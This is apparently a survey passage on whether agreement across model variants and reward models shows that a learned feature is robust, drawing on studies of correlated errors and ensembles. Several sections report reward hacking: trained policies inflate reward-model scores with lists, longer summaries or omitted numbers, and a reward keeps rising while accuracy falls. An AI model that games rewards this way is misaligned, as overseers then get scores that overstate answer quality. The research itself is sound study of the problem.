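### What a reward model keeps from its base model

Fine-tuning two base models on identical data doesn't always give them the same preferences. Christian and colleagues studied this in ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of two groups of words that psychologists have classified. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends").

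The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The difference was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect what the models treat as good.

The same difference was present in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. To find the words that distinguish two language models most, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities *p* and *q* that they give to the same answer:

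$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The difference in logarithms alone would favour words that both models almost never produce. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a hundred million and the other gives it one in a million, the difference in logarithms is 4.6, but the weighted score is only about 0.000002. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 scores 0.35. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" leaned more towards Llama than "Love" did in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

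The ten reward models had different training data, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed, then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training.

More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, which was small after about 100,000 comparisons, but Qwen remained different from both. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strongly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a term that preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved that model's preferences.

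The gap probably lasts because ordinary preference data contain little evidence about whether freedom is better than love. Training would then do little to change the base model's existing preference, much as MNLI contains few examples that would discourage BERT from relying on word overlap. Christian and colleagues examined mainly one-word answers, so it is less certain how much the bias affects the longer answers that reward models usually score.

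### Three training methods and the same shortcuts

Changing the training method while keeping the base model fixed might show which methods resist shortcuts. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared three:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a good answer.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.
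- Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers labelled good or bad.

Each method was applied to three Llama models, of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Either 10% or 90% of the training examples contained a shortcut. In one set, for instance, correct answers contained a date that the question didn't require, and in another the preferred response was always "no answer". The table gives accuracy on broader test data, averaged over the three models.

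| Task and shortcut | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Arithmetic, certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Questions on a document, a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document, answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
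| Questions on a document, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Robustness to a shortcut is about how much accuracy falls when the shortcut becomes more common. By that standard, SFT was the least robust method on questions about documents in the study by Shuieh and colleagues. Its accuracy fell by 11.9 and 35.7 percentage points, while DPO never lost more than 3 points in any of the study's nine settings. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in arithmetic and that SFT does better on document questions, which is true when the methods are compared by accuracy alone.

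These results don't establish that DPO resists shortcuts, because the methods were trained with different settings. SFT ran for three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO ran for one pass at 0.000003 and KTO for one pass at 0.000005. DPO may have changed the models so little that they learned neither the task nor the shortcut. The models' accuracy before this training would help show whether this happened, but the results don't include it. A fairer test would compare the methods after each had changed the model by the same amount, or would run each method at several learning rates.

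### Inside models trained in different ways

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of training methods in models' activations. They trained a Llama, a Qwen and a SmolLM model, each with 3 or 4 billion parameters, using six methods. These were DPO, KTO, two forms of reinforcement learning (PPO and GRPO), and two other methods that learn from preferences (SimPO and ORPO).

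For each layer, they subtracted the activations at the end of a rejected answer from those at the end of the preferred one. They then trained a linear probe to tell this difference from its negative. High accuracy means that a direction in that layer separates better answers from worse ones. KTO made better and worse answers easiest to separate, and GRPO also made them easier to separate than in the original models. PPO and SimPO had little effect. DPO and ORPO made separation harder in Llama and Qwen. According to the paper's crosscoder analysis, DPO rotated features that the original and trained models shared, whereas ORPO weakened them.

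Easier separation didn't mean better answers. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers to 80 questions, DPO raised Llama's score slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45, even though it made the preference harder to read. With KTO, the score was 6.31.

ORPO reduced Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41, but SmolLM's only from 4.84 to 4.70. The weakened features in Llama may therefore result from a training run that went badly wrong, and they show little about what ORPO does when it works. Sinha and colleagues say that claims about a method's internal effects should be limited to the base model and layer examined.

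Their results from sparse autoencoders need more caution. The paper gives a dictionary size of 4,096 latents, yet the latents it follows in Llama and Qwen are numbered 15,132 and 6,910, which are too high for a dictionary of that size. The autoencoders were also trained on only 200,000 tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found even 5 million too few for reproducible latents.

### Matching the method to the variant

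The table lists the kinds of variant from nearest to furthest. For all of them, it is useful to reinitialise and retrain a dictionary, or to test the models on text where a shortcut fails.

| What differs | What stays fixed | Suitable measures | Correction or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained weights, data, architecture | Identity stitching, CKA, loss barriers | Many more inputs than activations; several layers |
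| Pretraining seed | Data, recipe, architecture | CKA, Procrustes distance, stitching with a linear layer, matched latents | Alignment of coordinates; a second dictionary for each model |
| Training method | Starting model and, if possible, data | Probes, crosscoders, change in accuracy as a shortcut becomes more common | Equal amounts of training; scores for the starting model |
| Size | Model family, pretraining text, tokenizer | Nearest-neighbour overlap, bias-corrected CKA, shared invariances | Shuffling that includes the choice of layer; a check for other design changes; the target's general stability |
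| Architecture or family | Often only the fine-tuning data | Nearest-neighbour overlap on whole texts, stitching in both directions, shared invariances | Matching pieces of text; shuffling; each model stitched to itself |

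## Does agreement across models show that a feature is robust?

A comparison with the right controls can show that a feature recurs in several variants. To conclude that the feature is also robust, a researcher needs three premises:

1. The variants learn their features at least partly independently of one another.
2. A robust feature is more likely to recur than a spurious one.
3. The comparison detects recurrence.

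If all three hold, finding a feature in many variants makes it more likely that the feature is robust.

### The case for the argument

Comparing variants doesn't require anyone to suspect a shortcut first, as most ways of finding one do. It would therefore be useful even if agreement only made it more likely that a feature is robust.

The best argument that agreement shows robustness is that models can learn many different shortcuts but few robust features. A model may pick up a shortcut because of the order of its training examples or a quirk of its corpus, and these accidents will differ for another model. A feature that determines the correct answer is available to every model in every data set. Separately trained models should therefore differ in the shortcuts they learn but agree on the robust feature.

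Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 rests on similar reasoning. If voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes a related argument that averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to get high scores without giving better answers. The models in such an ensemble are draws from one distribution, such as different training runs. Averaging removes errors that vary between the draws, but errors shared by every run remain.

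### What five agreements are worth

Suppose a robust feature recurs in another variant with probability *p*ᵣ and a spurious one with probability *p*ₛ. If the variants are independent, finding the feature in *k* of them changes the odds that it is robust as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{robust}\mid k)}{P(\text{spurious}\mid k)}=\frac{P(\text{robust})}{P(\text{spurious})}\times\left(\frac{p_r}{p_s}\right)^k$$

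With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, each agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, and five agreements multiply them by 7.6. The table shows what happens if the variants are not independent, or if the shortcut is easier to learn than the robust feature. The last column assumes that the feature was equally likely to be robust or spurious beforehand.

| Case | *p*ᵣ | *p*ₛ | Five agreements multiply the odds by | Chance that the feature is robust |
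|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent variants | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7.6 | 88% |
| Five variants that behave as one | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Independent variants, easier shortcut | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

In the last case, every agreement counts against robustness, because a feature that turns up everywhere is probably the easy one.

Variants that lack a feature also change the odds that it is robust. If a robust feature appears in each variant with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.6, each variant that has the feature multiplies those odds by 1.5, and each that lacks it multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The combined factor is therefore only 1.3 for a feature found in four of five variants, and 0.21 for one found in three of five. Under these assumptions, a feature that most variants share can be more likely to be spurious than it was before the comparison.

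Real variants fall between fully independent and identical. In a simple model, all the variants give the same result with probability *c*, and otherwise their results are independent. If each variant agrees with probability *p*, the chance that all five agree is *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*⁵. The correlation between any two variants is also *c*.

| Correlation *c* | Five agreements multiply the odds by |
|---|---|
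| 0 | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 |

Adding variants doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence. At a correlation of 0.5, agreement among twenty variants multiplies the odds that a feature is robust by 1.7, which is less than agreement among five does. Twenty independent variants would rarely all agree, so unanimity suggests that they are acting like a single variant.

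### Reward models with the same faults

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how independent models are when they are trained from different random seeds. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into five reward models per task, giving 25 for each size and task. The three tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging chatbot answers, and judging whether a news summary is consistent with its source.

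The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For Reddit summaries, the 25 largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when choosing among new texts. For both summaries and chatbot answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest score to different candidates out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to give high scores to the text that one of them scored highest, while models from other runs gave it clearly lower scores. Reward models built from the same pretrained model therefore make similar errors.

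Eisenstein and colleagues next averaged the scores of five reward models at a time to choose the best of several summaries. They measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one from the same language model.

| Reward models used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

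The larger reward model was trained on the same data as the others, so it may have shared some of their errors. Ensembles still beat single reward models when the judge was PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. Varying the pretraining seed gave a further significant gain for summaries but not for chatbot answers.

The researchers also used the ensembles as the reward in reinforcement learning. Reward hacking was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles that varied the pretraining seed, but some faults persisted even with those ensembles:

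- Chatbot answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post also doubled in length.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

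People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and all five reward models extended that preference far beyond the lengths in their training data. A researcher looking for features the models shared would have found length, and could have mistaken this shortcut for a sign of quality.

### How many independent models are there?

Later studies have measured how far models' errors overlap. A common summary is the effective number of independent models. For *n* models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

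$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, each labeled by 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges to check labels for online products. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities.

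| Study | Models compared | Error correlation | Number | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Seven families, MNLI | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | Judges within and across families | 0.36 | 21 | 2.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimates from different models | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |

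The effective number describes the variance of an average. Hossain and colleagues point out that it doesn't mean two or three models could replace the whole panel.

Most of these models answered prompts without being fine-tuned for the task. The studies also compared errors rather than features, and two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Still, the MNLI results suggest that the models share a tendency. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. On those pairs, 51% of the errors were wrong answers of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all the pairs have that label.

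Even independent models could make errors on the same questions, because some questions are harder. Kohli allowed for this by simulating independent votes at each level of human disagreement. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time and the real majority 72%, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters as accurate as these models would almost never be unanimously wrong.

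*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when they have different architectures and come from different companies. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the three most accurate judges came from three different companies and had the highest correlation.

Evidence is mixed on whether models from the same family are more strongly correlated than models from different families. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Hossain and colleagues found higher correlations within families on one data set and lower ones on another. They also compared two judges that differed only in their training seed. The correlation between these judges was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

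### Independent draws with the same bias

A defender of the argument could reply that fine-tuning seeds are independent by construction, since a random number generator sets them. That is true, but it isn't the independence that the argument requires. Fortuna and Bertalanič separate the two by splitting each error into a part that every answer from the same model to the same question shares and a part that varies between answers:

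$$e_{jk}=\mu+c_j+u_{jk}$$

Here *j* is the question and *k* is the answer. μ is the model's overall bias, *c* is its additional bias on that question, and *u* is the random remainder. Errors are on a base-10 logarithmic scale, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

The random parts of the errors were almost uncorrelated between answers, with correlations of −0.01 to 0.03, so the answers were independent draws. But the bias on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. Averaging 30 answers from one model therefore reduced its error by only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79%.

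Similarly, the pretrained weights and the training data favour the same features in every fine-tuned copy of a model, whatever the seed. Christian and colleagues found that reward models can also inherit values from the base model they are built on. Training with more seeds gives a better estimate of what the shared weights and data produce, but it doesn't show whether the result is right.

Agreement can grow without much change in the shared bias. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model see one another's estimates and revise their own, the spread of the estimates fell by 93%, but the bias on each question barely changed.

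### Why the models' scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a set of reward models can't reveal an error that all of them make. Leaving out constant offsets, the score that model *j* gives an answer is its true quality *q* plus an error *e*ⱼ. For any number *h*,

$$q+e_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h)$$

The scores are the same whether the true quality is *q*, or it is *q* + *h* and every model's error is lower by *h*. Suppose three reward models give a long answer 8, 9 and 10. Its true quality may be 9, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or it may be 5, with errors of 3, 4 and 5. The models disagree by the same amount in both cases, so measuring their disagreement doesn't help distinguish the two either.

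A researcher therefore needs either outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer, or a further assumption about the models' errors. Adding another model as referee isn't enough, because Afrin and Shihab show that the referee's own errors look just like an error that all the other models share.

A model can learn to exploit such errors during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the judgments of several evaluators. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

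Ensembles can still help despite these results, because averaging removes errors that differ between members. In a small test on mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found that an ensemble of five judges chose slightly better answers than single judges did and overrated them less. But averaging would also make a shared shortcut look more reliable by removing the noise around it.

### When the minority is right

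The second premise, that robust features recur more often than spurious ones, fails in two of the best-studied collections of variants. Only 15 of the 278 models that Yang and Park pretrained generalised well after fine-tuning. A random sample of five of the 278 would include three or more that generalised well only about once in 700 draws, and would include none 76% of the time.

The 100 copies of BERT give a similar result. On HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, the minority of copies that did best would usually lose a majority vote.

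Agreement could still help identify the good representation among the 278 models if the poor models all went wrong in different ways and only the good representation recurred. A researcher would then need to look for the largest group of similar models, rather than for what most models share. This approach doesn't work for BERT, because all 100 copies made errors in the direction that the overlap rule predicts.

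Other evidence also suggests that different models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shortcuts can also persist across architectures, like the link BEE found between firefighters and fire trucks.

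Whether models share a shortcut depends largely on how easy it is to extract compared with the robust feature. If the robust feature is easier to extract, models may well not share the shortcut, and their agreement on a feature is evidence that it is robust. If the shortcut is easier to extract, agreement is evidence that the feature is not robust.

A researcher who knows which feature is easier for the model can choose suitable values for *p*ᵣ and *p*ₛ, but there is no obvious way to set them for an unknown feature. One option is to plant known shortcuts in similar data, fine-tune several variants, and count how often the planted and robust features recur. These rates would apply only if the unknown shortcuts behave like the planted ones.

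### Errors in detecting a match

Comparisons can miss a shared feature or report one that isn't there, and these errors affect the argument differently. Suppose another model shares a robust feature with probability 0.9 and a spurious one with probability 0.6. Suppose also that the comparison detects a shared feature 80% of the time and reports a match 20% of the time when the feature isn't shared. A robust feature produces a match with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a spurious one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Each match multiplies the odds that the feature is robust by 1.32, compared with 1.5 if the comparison made no errors. Five matches multiply the odds by 4.0 instead of 7.6.

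If the comparison never reported false matches, missing some real ones wouldn't weaken the evidence from those it found. Both probabilities would fall by the same proportion, so their ratio would stay at 1.5. Sparse autoencoders that miss many shared latents are therefore less of a problem for this argument than similarity scores that are high for latents the models don't share.

Usama and Chang report that untrained models scored higher than trained ones on both nearest-neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435) and CKA. Similarity that exists before training can't be evidence that models have learned the same robust feature.

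The researchers added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters to the original 14 to check whether the higher agreement on hard questions depended on model size. CKA was 0.901 on hard questions and 0.839 on easy ones, much as before. Among four models without instruction tuning, CKA was 0.962 on questions none of them solved and 0.827 on questions all of them solved.

Usama and Chang suggest that models' activations are more alike on hard questions because the models spread their attention more evenly over the text. In six models, attention was more spread out on questions that fewer models solved, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in magnitude. Usama and Chang acknowledge that this doesn't establish the cause.

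The pattern does not hold in every subject. Among the original 14 models, CKA was higher on hard questions by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for common misconceptions and 0.007 for everyday situations, but lower by 0.122 in mathematics. These differences average only 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the questions are pooled. Some of the pooled difference may therefore be due to which subjects the hard questions come from.

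The level of the scores is also suspicious, because CKA was much higher on the hard questions and on the easy ones than on all 800. Each subset has just over 200 questions, and having so few inputs may have inflated its scores. The comparisons may also have used different layers. The study is good evidence that high agreement can accompany wrong answers, but weaker evidence that failure makes models more alike.

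### From a shared feature to a shared use

Even a correct match may show only that several models contain a feature. The argument holds only if the models also use the feature to produce their answers, since a robust feature that goes unused doesn't improve those answers.

Usama and Chang report that models agree most in the layers before an answer is settled. They divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the difference exceeded 0.40 in 89 of 91 model pairs. If this result holds, the models process the question similarly but produce their answers differently. However, the paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

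The researchers deleted the directions that best predicted whether an answer was correct. This changed 1.5% of answers in a test on the five questions that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% in a wider test on 224 questions. Deleting a single attention head changed up to 63% of one model's answers, so the answers weren't generally hard to change. But the researchers point out that removing a whole head disrupts much more than information about correctness.

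The low figures apply only to the deleted directions, and the models may still use other shared features. To support the argument, a researcher would have to change the matched feature in every variant and show that the answers change in the same way. Even then, the overlap rule would pass the test if all the variants relied on it.

### Three seeds with mostly the same latents

A small replication gives some support for checking whether features recur. The original experiment fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model once each on bad medical advice and listed the latents that changed most. Ten latents in each model seemed related to the misaligned behaviour that followed. The replication fine-tuned both models with three seeds and compared the 200 most changed latents from each run.

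| | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Latents on all three lists | 145 | 158 |
| Misalignment-related latents on all three lists | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Misalignment-related latents on at least two lists | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The cutoff of 200 is arbitrary, and a small change in rank can make a latent miss it. In a check less sensitive to such changes, 93 to 100% of the 100 most changed latents from one seed were among the top 200 from the other seeds.

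Chance can't explain this much overlap. Even with a dictionary of only 10,000 latents, two random lists of 200 would share about four. The replication therefore makes it very unlikely that the original findings were an accident of one run. However, a researcher with a single Qwen run could have missed some of the ten latents.

The three runs for each model started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data, so the overlap shows how training on bad medical advice reliably changes that model. It doesn't show that the model should rely on the shared latents, which recurred because the training data consistently encouraged harmful answers.

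### What recurrence can rule out

As the replication illustrates, recurrence across runs is strong evidence that a feature is not an accident of one run. Suppose a quirk appears by accident in one run out of 100. The chance that two more independent runs both have it is 1 in 10,000. If the feature instead comes from something the runs share, and appears in 90% of them, that chance is 81%. Finding it in both runs therefore multiplies the odds against an accident by 8,100. With the probabilities used earlier, it multiplies the odds that the feature is robust rather than spurious by only 2.25.

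What else recurrence can rule out depends on what the variants have in common.

| What differs between variants | What recurrence makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | An accident of one fine-tuning run | The pretrained weights or the fine-tuning data |
| Pretraining seed | A quirk of one pretrained model | The pretraining text or the fine-tuning data |
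| Pretraining text and architecture | A quirk of one corpus or design | A shortcut in the fine-tuning data |
| Source of the fine-tuning data | A quirk of one data set | A habit common to all the sources |
| Whether the shortcut predicts the label | Reliance on that shortcut | Another shortcut that still works |

Using different fine-tuning data helps only if the new data lack the pattern that makes the shortcut work. Data written under different instructions, or taken from a source where nobody wrote sentences to fit a label, would be a better test than MNLI's unfamiliar genres.

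Choosing models only because their errors differ can mislead. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading commercial judges and those of small open ones. Adding five open judges to six commercial ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three of the commercial judges scored 93.3% without the other models. Some of the extra independence came from weaker models making mistakes that the stronger ones didn't.

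Variants are most informative when robust and spurious features conflict in their training data. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a new variant on data where word overlap no longer predicts entailment. A robust feature might still recur with probability 0.9, and the overlap rule with probability 0.1. A single agreement would then multiply the odds that the feature is robust by 9, which is more than five agreements between independent variants did in the original example.

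The researcher could also use such data to test the original model directly, without comparing it with another model. The new variant helps show whether the model could learn the task without the shortcut. If the variant's accuracy on ordinary MNLI stays the same, as it nearly did when McCoy and colleagues added pairs like those in HANS, the model didn't need the overlap rule to do well on that test.
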